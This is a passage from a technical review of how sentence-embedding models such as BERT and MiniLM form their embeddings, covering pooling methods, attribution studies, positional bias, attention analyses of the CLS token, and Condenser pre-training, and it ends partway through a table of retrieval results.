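A 2025 study split each token's vector into parts before averaging. It covered three models that use mean pooling: all-MiniLM-L6-v2, all-mpnet-base-v2 and a multilingual model from the E5 family. The study used 20,000 sentences (about 140,000 tokens) from the Brown corpus of American English.

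The researchers first checked what the token vectors contain using probes, small classifiers that predict a label from a vector. On MiniLM, a linear probe for part of speech scored 0.89 and a nonlinear one 0.94. Probes for a token's place in the sentence did poorly. The researchers then used dictionary learning, which approximates every token vector as a weighted sum of a fixed set of directions, called atoms:

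$$h_i \approx \sum_k z_{ik}\, d_k$$

The best dictionary for MiniLM had 64 atoms $d_k$. Averaging the weights $z_{ik}$ over the positions gives $\bar z_k$, and the embedding is then approximately $\sum_k \bar z_k d_k$. The contribution of atom $k$ is

$$c_k = \bar z_k\,(d_k \cdot e)$$

It is large when the sentence uses the atom heavily and the atom points in roughly the same direction as the embedding. A negative contribution means that the atom works against the others. If the reconstruction is exact, the contributions add up to the squared length of the embedding:

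$$\sum_k c_k = \Big(\sum_k \bar z_k d_k\Big)\cdot e = e \cdot e = \lVert e \rVert^2$$

If the reconstruction leaves an error $r = e - \sum_k \bar z_k d_k$, the total is $\lVert e \rVert^2 - r \cdot e$ instead. Some error is unavoidable here because MiniLM's vectors have 384 components and 64 atoms can span at most 64 dimensions. The position contributions from the start of this section have no such error, since $\sum_i (h_i/n)\cdot e$ equals $\lVert e \rVert^2$ exactly.

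A few atoms dominated the embeddings. The researchers divided each atom's contribution among parts of speech according to how often tokens of each kind activated it. Nouns, verbs and proper nouns contributed most, and punctuation contributed little. When they did the same for grammatical relations, the root of the sentence (the word on which all the others depend, usually the main verb), subjects and objects contributed most.

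These figures are totals, so they favour common classes such as nouns. Frequency can't be the whole explanation, because punctuation is common too and a sentence has only one root. A more serious concern is that the training was supervised, with part-of-speech and relation labels as additional targets, so it is unsurprising that some atoms line up with grammar, including one that mostly responds to adjectives modifying a noun. The ranking of the classes is more informative than the existence of such atoms.

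The method describes the final token vectors but doesn't trace how they formed. A large contribution from nouns may partly be information that attention moved to the noun positions from elsewhere, and the formula doesn't identify which head moved it or at which layer. The researchers also didn't remove an atom partway through the network and run the remaining layers, which would have tested its causal role.

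### Assigning a similarity score to pairs of tokens

Attribution methods can go back further than the final vectors. Möller, Nikolaev and Padó (2023), in *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders*, developed one for bi-encoders, which they call Siamese because both texts go through the same network. It extends integrated gradients, a technique that moves from an uninformative reference input to the real input in small steps and averages the gradient along the way. For text $a$ with reference $r_a$, this average is a matrix $J_a$, which holds the sensitivity of every embedding component to every input component. Each pair of input components then receives

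$$A_{ij} = (a - r_a)_i\,\big(J_a^{\top} J_b\big)_{ij}\,(b - r_b)_j$$

Summing the entries for each pair of tokens gives a token-by-token matrix whose entries add up to the similarity score. To make this hold exactly, Möller and colleagues had to subtract the reference's embedding from every embedding, replace the cosine with a dot product, and fine-tune the model again. Their best model, S-MPNet, then had a correlation with human similarity ratings (times 100) of 85.9, only slightly lower than the unmodified version's 87.6.

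The method can assign the score to the vectors at any layer. If it starts from the final vectors of a mean-pooled model, $J_a$ contains only the factor $1/n$, and the matrix entry for tokens $i$ and $j$ becomes

$$\frac{1}{nm}\,(h_i - r_i)\cdot(g_j - r'_j)$$

where $r_i$ and $r'_j$ are the final vectors of the two references. This is the token-pair average again, with a different zero point. Under CLS pooling every entry except CLS–CLS would be zero at this stage. S-MPNet evidently averages, because Möller and colleagues found that 95 per cent of its entries there were positive.

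That figure also shows how little the exact decomposition reveals. At layer 11, 38 per cent of the entries were negative. In one example, the word "poorly" reverses the meaning of a sentence, and its entries lower the score at intermediate layers but not with the final vectors. This is probably because every position carries much the same sentence-level information by the end, so nearly all pairs of positions are similar to some degree.

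Tracing attributions back to the input words takes a lot of computation. For S-MPNet, 50 steps at layer 9 brought the average error down to 0.005. Layer 7 needed 1,000 steps, and for shallower layers the error had not begun to settle after 2,500. A model based on RoBERTa (a retrained BERT) did better, with an error of about 0.01 at the input. The survey *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025) describes a 2024 follow-up by the same group that approximates attributions for existing models without fine-tuning, and reports that these correlate sufficiently with the exact ones.

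A short list of the strongest pairs is also an unreliable explanation. The top 5 per cent of pairs added up to 77 per cent of the score on average, but with a standard deviation of 133 percentage points. Möller and colleagues had to include 78 per cent of all pairs to bring the standard deviation below 5 points.

Vasileiou and Eberle used a different method, BiLRP, in *Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models* (2024). BiLRP works backwards from each embedding component, dividing the relevance at every layer among the inputs in proportion to what they contributed. It then multiplies the results for the two texts to score token pairs. With 768 components and two texts, this takes 1,536 backward passes, or about two minutes on their hardware. Because BiLRP treats attention weights as constants, it can assign relevance to a token whose content an attention head moved, but not to the queries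 and keys that made the head attend to that token.

To test the method against a known answer, they trained BERT to count the nouns that two sentences share, with a learned weighted average as the readout. The BiLRP scores had a cosine similarity of 0.81 with the correct pattern of noun pairs. Comparing the token vectors directly gave 0.67, largely because it also matched identical words that weren't nouns. The test puts the direct method at a slight disadvantage, since it leaves out the readout's learned weights.

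They then applied BiLRP to 1,379 sentence pairs from a standard similarity test. In BERT with CLS pooling and no fine-tuning, the token pairs that raised similarity most were noun–noun, noun–verb and noun–SEP. With mean pooling, SEP–SEP came first. Every pair of sentences contains exactly one SEP–SEP match, so this part of the score doesn't reflect their content. In Sentence-BERT, which also uses mean pooling but was trained for similarity, SEP–SEP mattered far less, and nouns and verbs contributed most. Möller and colleagues and the dictionary study also found a preference for nouns and verbs using different methods, although all three studies looked mainly at mean-pooled models.

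### Unequal words in an equal average

Older embedding methods averaged fixed word vectors and worked better when rare words had more weight than common ones. Mean pooling has no such weights, so Kurita and colleagues tested whether contrastive training teaches an encoder to supply them internally. They used integrated gradients to measure how strongly each input word affects the sentence embedding, and compared the result with the word's information gain:

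$$\mathrm{KL}(w) = \mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\text{sent}}(\cdot \mid w)\,\big\Vert\,P(\cdot)\big)$$

Here $P(\cdot)$ is the overall distribution of words, and $P_{\text{sent}}(\cdot \mid w)$ is their distribution in sentences that contain $w$. The value is low for "the", which occurs with almost any word, and high for a word that narrows down the topic.

They ran a linear regression for each model on 3,000 sentences. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in word influence that information gain explains, and the slope is how steeply influence rises with information gain. Both are multiplied by 100. Each row compares a pre-trained model with its fine-tuned version.

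| Model pair | Readout | $R^2$ before | $R^2$ after | Slope before | Slope after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, unsupervised SimCSE | CLS | 0.0 | 32.4 | 0.2 | 17.3 |
| RoBERTa, unsupervised SimCSE | CLS | 2.0 | 29.7 | 5.0 | 17.5 |
| BERT, Sentence-BERT | mean | 24.4 | 22.9 | 7.9 | 16.1 |
| RoBERTa, Sentence-RoBERTa | mean | 4.2 | 31.4 | 5.5 | 24.0 |
| MPNet, all-mpnet-base-v2 | mean | 0.6 | 21.6 | −2.6 | 21.0 |

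SimCSE is a contrastive training method. In these CLS models, the readout also includes an MLP on top of the CLS vector. The slope rose in every case under both readouts. The original Sentence-BERT is the exception in $R^2$, since plain BERT with mean pooling already had an $R^2$ of 24.4.

An encoder can therefore weight words unequally even though the average weights positions equally. It can make some final vectors longer or spread information from an informative word to many positions, and Kurita and colleagues' measure doesn't distinguish the two. Information gain also leaves about two thirds or more of the variation unexplained. Their theoretical argument for the link assumes dot products instead of cosines and ignores the effect of context on word vectors, so it is better as a motivation than as an account of a deep transformer.

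### Why early text counts for more

In *Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models*, Lee, Goel and Ramchandran (2024) argue that equal weights make a mean-pooled model treat the beginning and end of a text alike, so any preference for certain positions must come from position encodings or training. The argument doesn't cover all the models they tested, because E5-Large-v2 uses mean pooling but BGE-m3 uses CLS pooling.

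Their experiments showed that embeddings clearly favour the beginning of a document. In models that use rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, inserting irrelevant text equal to 20 per cent of the document's length reduced the cosine similarity with the original embedding to 0.819 at the start, but only to 0.968 at the end. Text inserted at the start also shifts everything after it to new positions, which may explain part of the larger drop. Lee and colleagues also ran a regression on shuffled documents, which avoids this problem. They approximated each document's embedding as a weighted sum of its sentences' embeddings, and earlier sentences still tended to have larger weights, although the correlation between position and weight was weak (−0.08 to −0.13, depending on the type of position encoding).

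*An Empirical Study of Position Bias in Modern Information Retrieval* (2025) compared embeddings of whole texts with embeddings of their parts. On one dataset, embeddings of whole texts from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, whose readout isn't public, had a cosine similarity of 0.87 with the beginning, 0.75 with the middle and 0.73 with the end. Texts often open with a summary, so part of this difference may come from their content rather than position bias.

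In *Information Representation Fairness in Long-Document Embeddings*, Schuhmacher, Michail and colleagues (2026) ruled out that explanation by joining three to six Wikipedia articles into one document and changing their order. They tested mGTE, which takes its embedding from a start token equivalent to CLS, and jina-v3, which uses mean pooling. In both models, an article's embedding was closer to the document's embedding when the article came first than when it came later.

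For jina-v3 the position sum helps to explain this. If article $s$ takes up $n_s$ of the document's $n$ tokens, and $\bar h_s$ is the mean of its final vectors as computed within the document, then, leaving aside the special tokens,

$$e = \sum_s \frac{n_s}{n}\,\bar h_s$$

The first article gets no extra weight in this formula. Schuhmacher and colleagues also measured how close each $\bar h_s$ is to the embedding of the same article on its own. The first article's was closest, and those of later articles were further away. So the average weights all positions equally, but the vectors at later positions represent their own article less well. One possible cause is that attention copies early content into later positions, though the measurement doesn't establish that.

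CLS pooling offers a more direct explanation of the bias, because a single position has to gather information from the whole text. Schuhmacher and colleagues found that the start token in mGTE attends most to the first 128 tokens of text when attention is averaged over the last six layers. They concluded that this only partly explains the bias. *LMK > CLS* attributes a similar pattern to rotary encoding, which tends to weaken attention over long distances, so a token at position 0 attends less to the end of a document. According to the paper, training on short texts makes the bias worse.

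Switching to mean pooling doesn't reliably remove an encoder's preference for early text. *CLIP Is Shortsighted* (2026) tried it on the text encoders of CLIP, a family of models that match captions with images. These encoders normally represent a caption by a single token at its end. Averaging all the tokens instead left the preference in place and reduced performance by 1 to 2 per cent.

The best evidence on the cause comes from a training experiment in *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?* (Yu, Han and Park, 2026). The researchers generated search queries that only the beginning, the middle or the end of a Wikipedia article could answer. They fine-tuned eight models separately on about 41,000 examples of each kind, and on an even mixture of the three. BERT-base and two sizes of ModernBERT used CLS pooling, Longformer-base used mean pooling, and four text-generating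 models used last-token pooling. For four of the eight models, the table gives one minus the ratio of the model's worst to best retrieval score across answer positions, so 0 means no sensitivity to position.

| Model | Readout | Trained on beginnings | Trained on middles | Trained on ends | Even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | CLS | 0.281 | 0.371 | 0.533 | 0.136 |
| ModernBERT-large | CLS | 0.348 | 0.166 | 0.335 | 0.082 |
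| Longformer-base | mean | 0.304 | 0.236 | 0.331 | 0.143 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | last token | 0.395 | 0.283 | 0.409 | 0.068 |

Before fine-tuning, the encoders slightly favoured the beginning of the text. Afterwards, all eight models favoured the part that their training data emphasised, and training on the even mixture made each of them least sensitive to position. To isolate the effect of pooling, Yu and colleagues also trained ModernBERT-base with CLS, mean, last-token and max pooling, which takes the largest value of each component over all positions. The choice of pooling affected overall accuracy, but the preferred position followed the training data in all four cases. This comparison used one encoder and synthetic queries, so it doesn't rule out smaller effects of pooling elsewhere.

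ModernBERT's attention windows keep CLS from attending to distant text in most layers, but the model still learned to favour the end of a passage. On a test with longer passages, CLS-pooled ModernBERT-large scored 0.743 on answers near the end after training on answers near the end, and 0.447 after training on answers near the beginning.

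## What attention patterns say about the classification token in BERT

BERT's architecture allows the CLS token to collect information about a text in any of the 12 layers, but doesn't determine which layers a trained model uses for this. The first studies of this question, in 2019 and 2020, mostly examined attention weights, which are easy to extract and seem to show which positions exchange information.

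In a head's attention matrix, row 0 contains the weights $A_{0j}$ that the CLS position places on the other positions, and column 0 contains the weights $A_{i0}$ that they place on CLS. CLS is a collector if it gathers information through its row and keeps it for the readout. It is also a relay if other positions then read that information through the column.

CLS pooling works only if the CLS token collects information from the other tokens. Under mean pooling, CLS could matter a great deal as a relay, because if it passed a summary of the text to every position, the average would keep that summary in full. Much of what these studies report about "attention to CLS" concerns the CLS column of the attention matrix, which shows how much other tokens attend to CLS, so it isn't evidence about when CLS collects information from them.

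### Where BERT's attention goes

Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, ran BERT-base on 1,000 Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens. Each passage was two consecutive paragraphs with a SEP after each. The heads attended heavily to CLS in the early layers, to SEP in the middle layers, and to full stops and commas in the late ones. In layers 6 to 10 (papers on BERT usually number the layers from 1 to 12), more than half of all attention went to SEP. Uniform attention would give two SEP tokens out of 128 only 1.6 per cent.

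Clark and colleagues doubted that SEP gathers a summary of its paragraph for other positions to read, because the SEP positions put more than 90 per cent of their own attention on the two SEP tokens and so took in very little from the words. Heads also seemed to attend to SEP when their function didn't apply. In one head, the direct object of a verb attends to that verb, while words that aren't nouns mostly attend to SEP. A head's attention weights must sum to one, so the weight has to go somewhere even when the function doesn't apply. Clark and colleagues called this use of SEP a "no-op", a programmer's term for an instruction that does nothing.

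They tested the idea with gradients. BERT's main pre-training task is to predict masked words, and they measured how strongly the loss on this task responds to a small change in each attention weight. From layer 5 onwards, where attention to SEP becomes high, the gradients for that attention were very small, so attending slightly more or less to SEP made little difference to the predictions.

This is reasonable evidence about the word positions but much weaker evidence about CLS. BERT predicts a masked word from the final vector at that word's position, not from the final CLS vector. In the last layer, the CLS row of the attention matrix affects only the CLS vector, so its gradient in this test is zero no matter where CLS attends.

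Clark and colleagues also measured how widely CLS spreads its own attention, using the entropy of its row:

$$H = -\sum_j A_{0j} \ln A_{0j}$$

In most layers, the entropy of attention from CLS was close to the average for all positions. In the last layer it rose to 3.89 nats, which is what uniform attention over about 49 tokens would give ($e^{3.89} \approx 49$). Clark et al. explained this by next-sentence prediction, the second pre-training task, which uses the final CLS vector. The paper on Condenser, a later pre-training method, took such patterns as a sign that CLS is largely inactive in the middle layers. Entropy alone can't establish that. A head that puts all its attention on "froze" has an entropy of zero, but it may bring CLS the word that matters. Broad attention doesn't guarantee a useful summary either, since the CLS vector of pre-trained BERT did poorly in Reimers and Gurevych's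 similarity tests.

*Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) found a similar shift in attention, from CLS in the early layers to SEP in the later ones, after fine-tuning BERT-base on seven language tasks. For six of the seven, fine-tuning changed the attention maps most in the last two layers. In the final layer's CLS row, which matters most for a readout, CLS attended most to SEP in four tasks and to punctuation in the other three, including STS-B, a test of sentence similarity.

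So even a model fine-tuned to judge similarity did not attend most to nouns or verbs in its last step. However, this model was a cross-encoder, which takes both sentences in one input, so it could compare words across them, which a bi-encoder can't do. Kovaleva and colleagues found two heads that it relied on heavily, and both gave high weights to words that occur in both sentences.

They also replaced a head's attention weights with $1/n$ everywhere, so that each position received a plain average of the value vectors. On every task, doing this to certain heads improved the score, by up to 1.2 percentage points. Doing it to the whole first layer raised the score on RTE, the smallest dataset, by 3.2 points. Choosing the best of 144 heads exaggerates such gains, but the experiment shows that a striking attention pattern may contribute little to performance.

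### A large weight on a short vector

An attention weight is only one of two factors in what a head moves. Leaving out biases, the output of a head at the CLS position is

$$o_0 = \sum_j A_{0j}\, f(x_j), \qquad f(x_j) = W_O W_V x_j$$

*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi et al., 2020) proposes measuring the length of each complete term, $\lVert A_{0j} f(x_j) \rVert$, instead of the weight $A_{0j}$ alone.

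Suppose that a head at the CLS position attends only to SEP, with a weight of 0.8, and to "froze", with a weight of 0.2. Let the transformed vectors be $f(x_{\text{SEP}}) = (0.1, 0)$ and $f(x_{\text{froze}}) = (0, 2)$. The head's output is

$$0.8 \cdot (0.1, 0) + 0.2 \cdot (0, 2) = (0.08, 0) + (0, 0.4) = (0.08, 0.4)$$

An attention map would show SEP receiving four times as much attention as "froze", but "froze" contributes five times as much to the output.

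Using almost the same Wikipedia data as Clark and colleagues, Kobayashi and colleagues found that CLS, SEP and punctuation contribute little in BERT despite their large attention weights, because the model tends to pair large weights with short vectors. The rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69 for SEP and −0.34 for CLS, but only −0.06 for ordinary words. Common words also had shorter vectors than rare ones, although their attention weights were nearly the same.

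These averages cover all attending positions, so they don't measure the CLS row separately. But $f(x_j)$ is the same whichever position attends to $x_j$, so if the transformed SEP vector is short, CLS can't get much from it either. However, Kobayashi and colleagues studied pre-trained BERT, and fine-tuning could lengthen the vector in the last layers, where Kovaleva and colleagues saw the largest changes.

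The formula also explains Clark and colleagues' gradients. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to a head's output at position $i$. The gradient with respect to one attention weight is then

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A_{ij}} = g \cdot f(x_j)$$

This is necessarily small when $f(x_j)$ is short, so the small gradients and the short vectors are closely related findings, not two independent confirmations of the no-op idea. These findings also don't show that BERT could do without attention to SEP. Removing SEP from the example would force the head to put its full weight on "froze", which would make its output five times as large in that direction.

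*On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) uses linear algebra to show that different attention weights can produce exactly the same output. The value vectors in a BERT-base head have 64 components, so in a text of more than 64 tokens, some of the vectors must be combinations of others. With 128 tokens, the weights can change in at least 64 independent directions without affecting the head's output. Brunner and colleagues removed the part of the weights that has no effect on the output and called the rest "effective attention". The peak at SEP in the middle layers then disappeared.

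This correction has no effect on most short texts. The value vectors of a six-token sentence, for example, are usually linearly independent, which makes its effective attention identical to its ordinary attention. Measuring vector lengths works for texts of any length, but it can also mislead, because two long contributions in opposite directions cancel.

### What CLS already holds

A head's output is also only an addition to the vector already at that position. Kobayashi and colleagues took this into account a year later, in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021). They split the output of each attention block (attention, residual connection and layer normalisation) into a part that comes from other positions and a part that comes from the position itself, and defined the mixing ratio as

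$$r_i = \frac{\lVert \text{part from other positions} \rVert}{\lVert \text{part from other positions} \rVert + \lVert \text{part from position } i \rVert}$$

The average over all tokens and layers depends heavily on what the calculation includes.

| What the calculation includes | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights only | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| Attention weights and vector lengths | 85.2% | 84.4% |
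| Attention weights, with the residual assumed to count for half | 48.6% | 47.9% |
| Vector lengths and the actual residual | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| Vector lengths, residual and layer normalisation | 18.8% | 16.2% |

At each layer, a position therefore keeps most of what it had, even though an attention map makes it look as if it takes nearly everything from its surroundings. This may be why Kovaleva and colleagues could make the attention of whole heads uniform without hurting performance much. Mixing was also stronger in the early layers than in the late ones, which fits poorly with the idea that positions generally collect most of their information at the end.

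The CLS vector can contain a lot of information from other tokens even when its mixing ratio is low, because what the position retains in layer 8 includes everything it collected in layers 1 to 7. If each block replaced 19 per cent of the vector, only about 8 per cent of the original would remain after twelve blocks. This calculation is crude, since vector lengths don't add up that way.

Length also isn't the same as information. Suppose that in the two-token example the CLS vector was $(3, 0)$ before the head added $(0.08, 0.4)$. The mixing ratio, leaving out normalisation, is

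$$\frac{0.41}{0.41 + 3} \approx 0.12$$

Now suppose that for the sentence with "flooded" the head adds $(0.08, -0.4)$ to the same $(3, 0)$. The head supplies only 12 per cent of the total length but accounts for the entire difference between the two sentences. The 0.08 from SEP is the same in both, so it carries no information about either. If these were the final vectors, their cosine similarity would be 0.97, so information can be present in the CLS vector and still barely affect a similarity score. Measuring what CLS has collected would require comparing its vector across texts.

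### Tracing CLS back to the input words

Attention maps have a further limitation when the question is about words, because by layer 10 the vector at the position of "froze" includes information from the whole sentence. Brunner and colleagues therefore traced the hidden vectors back to the input. For the vector $h_j^{(\ell)}$ at position $j$ after layer $\ell$, they defined the contribution of input token $i$ as

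$$c_{ij}^{(\ell)} = \frac{\lVert \partial h_j^{(\ell)} / \partial x_i \rVert}{\sum_k \lVert \partial h_j^{(\ell)} / \partial x_k \rVert}$$

where $x_i$ is the starting vector at position $i$. This measures how much the hidden vector would change if one input vector changed slightly, as a share of the total over all inputs.

The measurements used pre-trained BERT and 408 sentence pairs from a paraphrase dataset, with an average of 58 tokens per pair. A token's median share in the vector at its own position was 30.6 per cent after the first layer and 10.7 per cent after the last. Most of the rest came from nearby tokens, except at CLS, where most of the context came from around the first SEP, which separates the two sentences and is roughly 30 positions away. The tokens directly before and after that SEP contributed the most, and the second sentence contributed somewhat more than the first.

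Brunner and colleagues attributed this to next-sentence prediction. Suppose the first text ends with "The river froze overnight." and the second begins "By noon it had thawed." Words near the join, such as "it", which needs an antecedent, provide some of the best clues to whether the two texts belong together. Only the final CLS vector feeds this decision, and the last layer's CLS row affects no other part of the pre-training loss. Training therefore pushes CLS in that layer to collect whatever helps with a yes-or-no answer, which may be far less than the meaning of both texts.

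The explanation is plausible, but other causes could produce the same peak. The segment vector changes at the boundary, so BERT may use the tokens there to locate the boundary. In one pair that Brunner and colleagues print, the tokens on either side of SEP are a full stop and a quotation mark, which carry little meaning. Repeating the measurement on RoBERTa, whose pre-training leaves out next-sentence prediction, would help test this. If the peak remained, next-sentence prediction could not be the only cause.

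The gradient measure also has a weakness that Kobayashi and colleagues pointed out in 2020. It captures sensitivity and ignores the size of what is moved. Within a single head, the gradient of the output with respect to an incoming vector is

$$\frac{\partial o_i}{\partial x_j} = A_{ij}\, W_O W_V + \text{(effect of } x_j \text{ on the weights)}$$

The matrix $W_O W_V$ is the same for all tokens, so the size of the first term depends only on the attention weight. In the two-token example, this term is four times as large for SEP as for "froze", which is the same error as in the attention map.

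*Telling BERT's Full Story* (Pascual, Brunner and Wattenhofer, 2020) compared attention weights with gradient contributions inside each head, on 1,800 inputs of at most 64 tokens, and found correlations above 0.85 in 90 per cent of the heads. Pascual and colleagues took this as validation of the gradient method, but some of the agreement follows from the formula above, and both measures miss the same thing. Their other main result doesn't depend on this validation. When they traced contributions back to the input words, the pattern differed markedly from the attention maps and was much more even across positions, especially after layer 4. They concluded that attention maps can describe what a head does with its immediate inputs but can't support claims about the original words.

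The boundary result comes from sentence pairs. A sentence-embedding bi-encoder receives a sentence such as "The river froze overnight" on its own, with a single SEP at the end. The peak at the join therefore can't show what CLS collects from a single sentence, even in the same pre-trained model.

### Whether other positions read CLS back

Other positions attend heavily to CLS in BERT's early layers, but CLS cannot pass them information about the text in the first layer, because its vector is still the same for every text. From the second layer on, it could pass on what it collected in the first. However, Kobayashi and colleagues found that the transformed vectors for CLS are short, which suggests that other positions receive much less from it than the attention maps imply. In 2020, the survey *A Primer in BERTology* (Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky) described the functions of special tokens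 as "not yet well understood".

*FlowCut* (Tong, Jin and colleagues, 2025) makes a more recent argument for a relay, using image encoders that split an image into patches and process them together with a CLS token. In the early layers, each patch attended mainly to its neighbours and to CLS, while CLS attended broadly to the whole image. In the deeper layers, the patches and CLS all concentrated their attention on the same few distant "hub" patches. Tong and colleagues reasoned that a patch with little direct access to distant parts of the image must have received information about them through CLS, which they called a "global information relay".

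The attention maps are consistent with a relay, but they could also arise without one. Some patches might have features that attract attention from every position, in which case patches and CLS would converge on the same hubs even if CLS relayed nothing. Information could also spread from neighbour to neighbour. Tong and colleagues found that CLS attended strongly to some patches with short value vectors, the same discrepancy that Kobayashi and colleagues had found in BERT.

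They used their analysis to discard image patches before passing the rest to a language model. Keeping 64 of 576 patches preserved 96 per cent of the original performance. This shows that their scores, which combine attention from CLS with two other criteria, identify dispensable patches well, but it doesn't test whether patches receive information through CLS. For encoders without a CLS token, the method uses an average of all the tokens instead.

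For text encoders, the idea that CLS acts as a relay, gathering information from other positions and passing it back to them, is a hypothesis to test. Clark and colleagues' check on SEP is a partial model for that test, since they examined whether a suspected relay gathers any information to pass on. CLS would probably pass the same check because it attends broadly in the last layer, but a relay has to gather information early enough for other positions to read it in later layers.

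A direct test would let CLS collect information as usual but stop the other positions from reading it, by replacing the value vector they read from CLS with its average over many texts and leaving the attention weights unchanged. Blocking their attention to CLS would be a worse test, because any head that attends to CLS by default would have to move that weight to the words, which alone might change the output. If the replacement substantially changed a mean-pooled embedding, the text-specific content of CLS must have been reaching the other positions. The effect on a CLS-pooled embedding would show whether information leaves CLS and later returns to it.

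### What a map can rule out

Observational evidence is better at ruling out routes than at confirming them. A head moves $A_{ij} f(x_j)$ from position $j$ to position $i$, so a position with a tiny weight can contribute much only if its transformed vector is extremely long. In the BERT-base head where Kobayashi and colleagues found the most variation, these lengths ranged from about 1 to 13. With a weight of 0.001, even the longest vector would contribute only 0.013. If every head in a layer gave "froze" such a low weight in the CLS row, one could reasonably conclude that CLS receives almost nothing directly from that position in that layer. Information about the word could still reach CLS through another position that had attended to it in an earlier layer.

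A large contribution is harder to interpret. Its length shows that a head has written something substantial into the CLS vector, but later layers may overwrite it or never use it, and the final similarity score may not depend on it. For example, the broad attention in BERT's last layer shows that CLS reads from much of the text at that point, but the CLS vector could have been nearly complete by layer 8 or could take most of its content from the last layer. Replacing the CLS vector at different depths, as Chen and colleagues did for TAS-B, can distinguish these cases.

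## How training makes a readout position carry the sentence

In BERT, the CLS position can attend to the whole text, but that alone doesn't make its final vector a summary. The model outputs 768 numbers at CLS, just as it does at position 7, even if training never used the CLS vector. The information in those numbers depends largely on which final vectors the training loss used.

### What each training task asks of CLS

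The loss for masked-word prediction uses only the final vectors at the positions of the hidden tokens:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i \in M} \log P(w_i \mid h_i)$$

Here $M$ is the set of hidden positions and $w_i$ is the original token. CLS is never in $M$, so $h_0$ doesn't appear in the loss. If a model trains on this task alone, as RoBERTa does, its final CLS vector gets no gradient. The last layer still computes this vector, but with weights fitted to other positions. In earlier layers, CLS can affect the loss only through word positions that attend to it. Training could therefore make CLS useful to other positions in the middle layers without making its final vector a summary of the sentence.

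Next-sentence prediction trains the final CLS vector, but its yes-or-no label provides at most one bit of information per pair of texts. In a 128-token input, BERT's training hides about 19 tokens (15 per cent), and identifying each one from a vocabulary of 30,000 takes up to 15 bits. Many hidden words are easy to guess, so the real figure is lower, but the word positions still get a far richer training signal than CLS.

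Contrastive fine-tuning trains the model through whichever readout the designer chose. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding. CLS pooling passes all of $g$ to $h_0$, the final vector at position 0, while mean pooling passes $g/n$ to each of the $n$ final vectors. The last layer's MLP therefore receives gradient only through position 0 under CLS pooling, but through every position under mean pooling.

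Under CLS pooling, the training signal can reach the other positions only through attention. If $g'$ is the gradient at the output of one last-layer head at position 0, the value vector at position $j$ receives

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial v_j} = A_{0j}\, W_O^{\top} g'$$

Suppose that after pre-training, CLS puts a weight of 0.8 on SEP and 0.05 on each of the four words in the river sentence. The value vector at SEP then gets a training signal 16 times as strong as the one at "froze". Fine-tuning also changes the attention weights, so the imbalance may not last, but correcting it may take many training examples.

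### Condenser

In *Condenser*, Gao and Callan (2021) proposed making this correction before fine-tuning. They argued that BERT-based bi-encoders are hard to train because BERT lacks "structural readiness", so fine-tuning uses many of its updates to rearrange attention.

Gao and Callan concluded from Clark and colleagues' attention maps that CLS "remains dormant in many middle layers". The maps show that in most middle layers, CLS attends in much the same way as the word positions, and other positions don't attend to it. In the last layer, it attends broadly. These patterns don't establish that CLS is dormant, because attention maps don't measure how much text-specific information its vector gains in the middle layers. If CLS attends like a word position, it may well be collecting context like one. Because other positions don't attend to it, it isn't passing information to them, but a CLS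 readout doesn't need it to.

They also argued that an effective bi-encoder should gather information at CLS through all its layers. TAS-B may be a counterexample, since the relevance signal that Chen and colleagues traced reaches CLS only in the last two of the model's six layers.

Condenser starts with BERT-base and divides its 12 layers into six early and six late ones. Take "The river froze overnight" with "froze" hidden. Layers 0 to 5 produce six early vectors, and layers 6 to 11 turn these into six late vectors. On top sits a two-layer transformer that Gao and Callan call the Condenser head (it is unrelated to attention heads). Its input combines vectors from two depths:

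$$\big(h_0^{\text{late}},\; h_1^{\text{early}},\; h_2^{\text{early}},\; \dots,\; h_5^{\text{early}}\big)$$

From these, the Condenser head has to predict "froze" at position 3. Gao and Callan discard the head after pre-training, which leaves an encoder with exactly BERT's architecture but different weights. Fine-tuning uses $h_0^{\text{late}}$ as the embedding.

The Condenser head receives the results of layers 6 to 11 only through the late CLS vector. If those layers compute that the sentence is about cold weather, the head can use this to predict the hidden word only if that vector contains it. The early vectors supply local details, for example that a verb probably follows "river", so CLS doesn't have to carry them.

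If the Condenser head received the late vectors at every position, the whole model would be an ordinary 14-layer encoder, and training would not particularly encourage it to use CLS. If the head received only the late CLS vector, that vector would have to store the text almost word for word.

Even so, the design only encourages the model to use CLS. The Condenser head could predict the hidden words from the early vectors without using CLS, which would still give it eight layers of processing in total. Training therefore favours using CLS only to the extent that six more layers improve those predictions. Condenser's second loss is ordinary masked-word prediction from the late vectors at the word positions. It keeps the randomly initialised Condenser head from disrupting BERT's weights, and the late layers can satisfy it without using CLS.

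Gao and Callan trained Condenser for eight epochs on BERT's original data (Wikipedia and a collection of books), which took about a week on four consumer graphics cards. They didn't have the budget to try other ways of dividing the layers.

### How well Condenser retrieves

They then fine-tuned BERT and Condenser for search and compared both with ICT (inverse cloze task), a version of BERT pre-trained with a contrastive loss to match a segment of a passage with the whole passage. ICT's pre-training therefore already used an embedding as the readout.

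On MS MARCO, a set of queries from the Bing search engine, the metric is MRR@10. Each query scores one divided by the rank of the first relevant passage, or zero if the top ten contain none. For Natural Questions and TriviaQA, the metric is top-20 accuracy, the share of queries for which the top 20 texts contain the answer (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2022, *Dense Text Retrieval based on Pretrained Language Models*).

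| Test | Training queries | BERT | ICT | Condenser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO (MRR@10) | 1,000 | 0.156 | 0.175 | 0.192 |
| MS MARCO (MRR@10) | about 500,000 | 0.309 | 0.307 | 0.338 |
| Natural Questions (top 20, %) | 1,000 | 66.6 | 72.9 | 72.7 |
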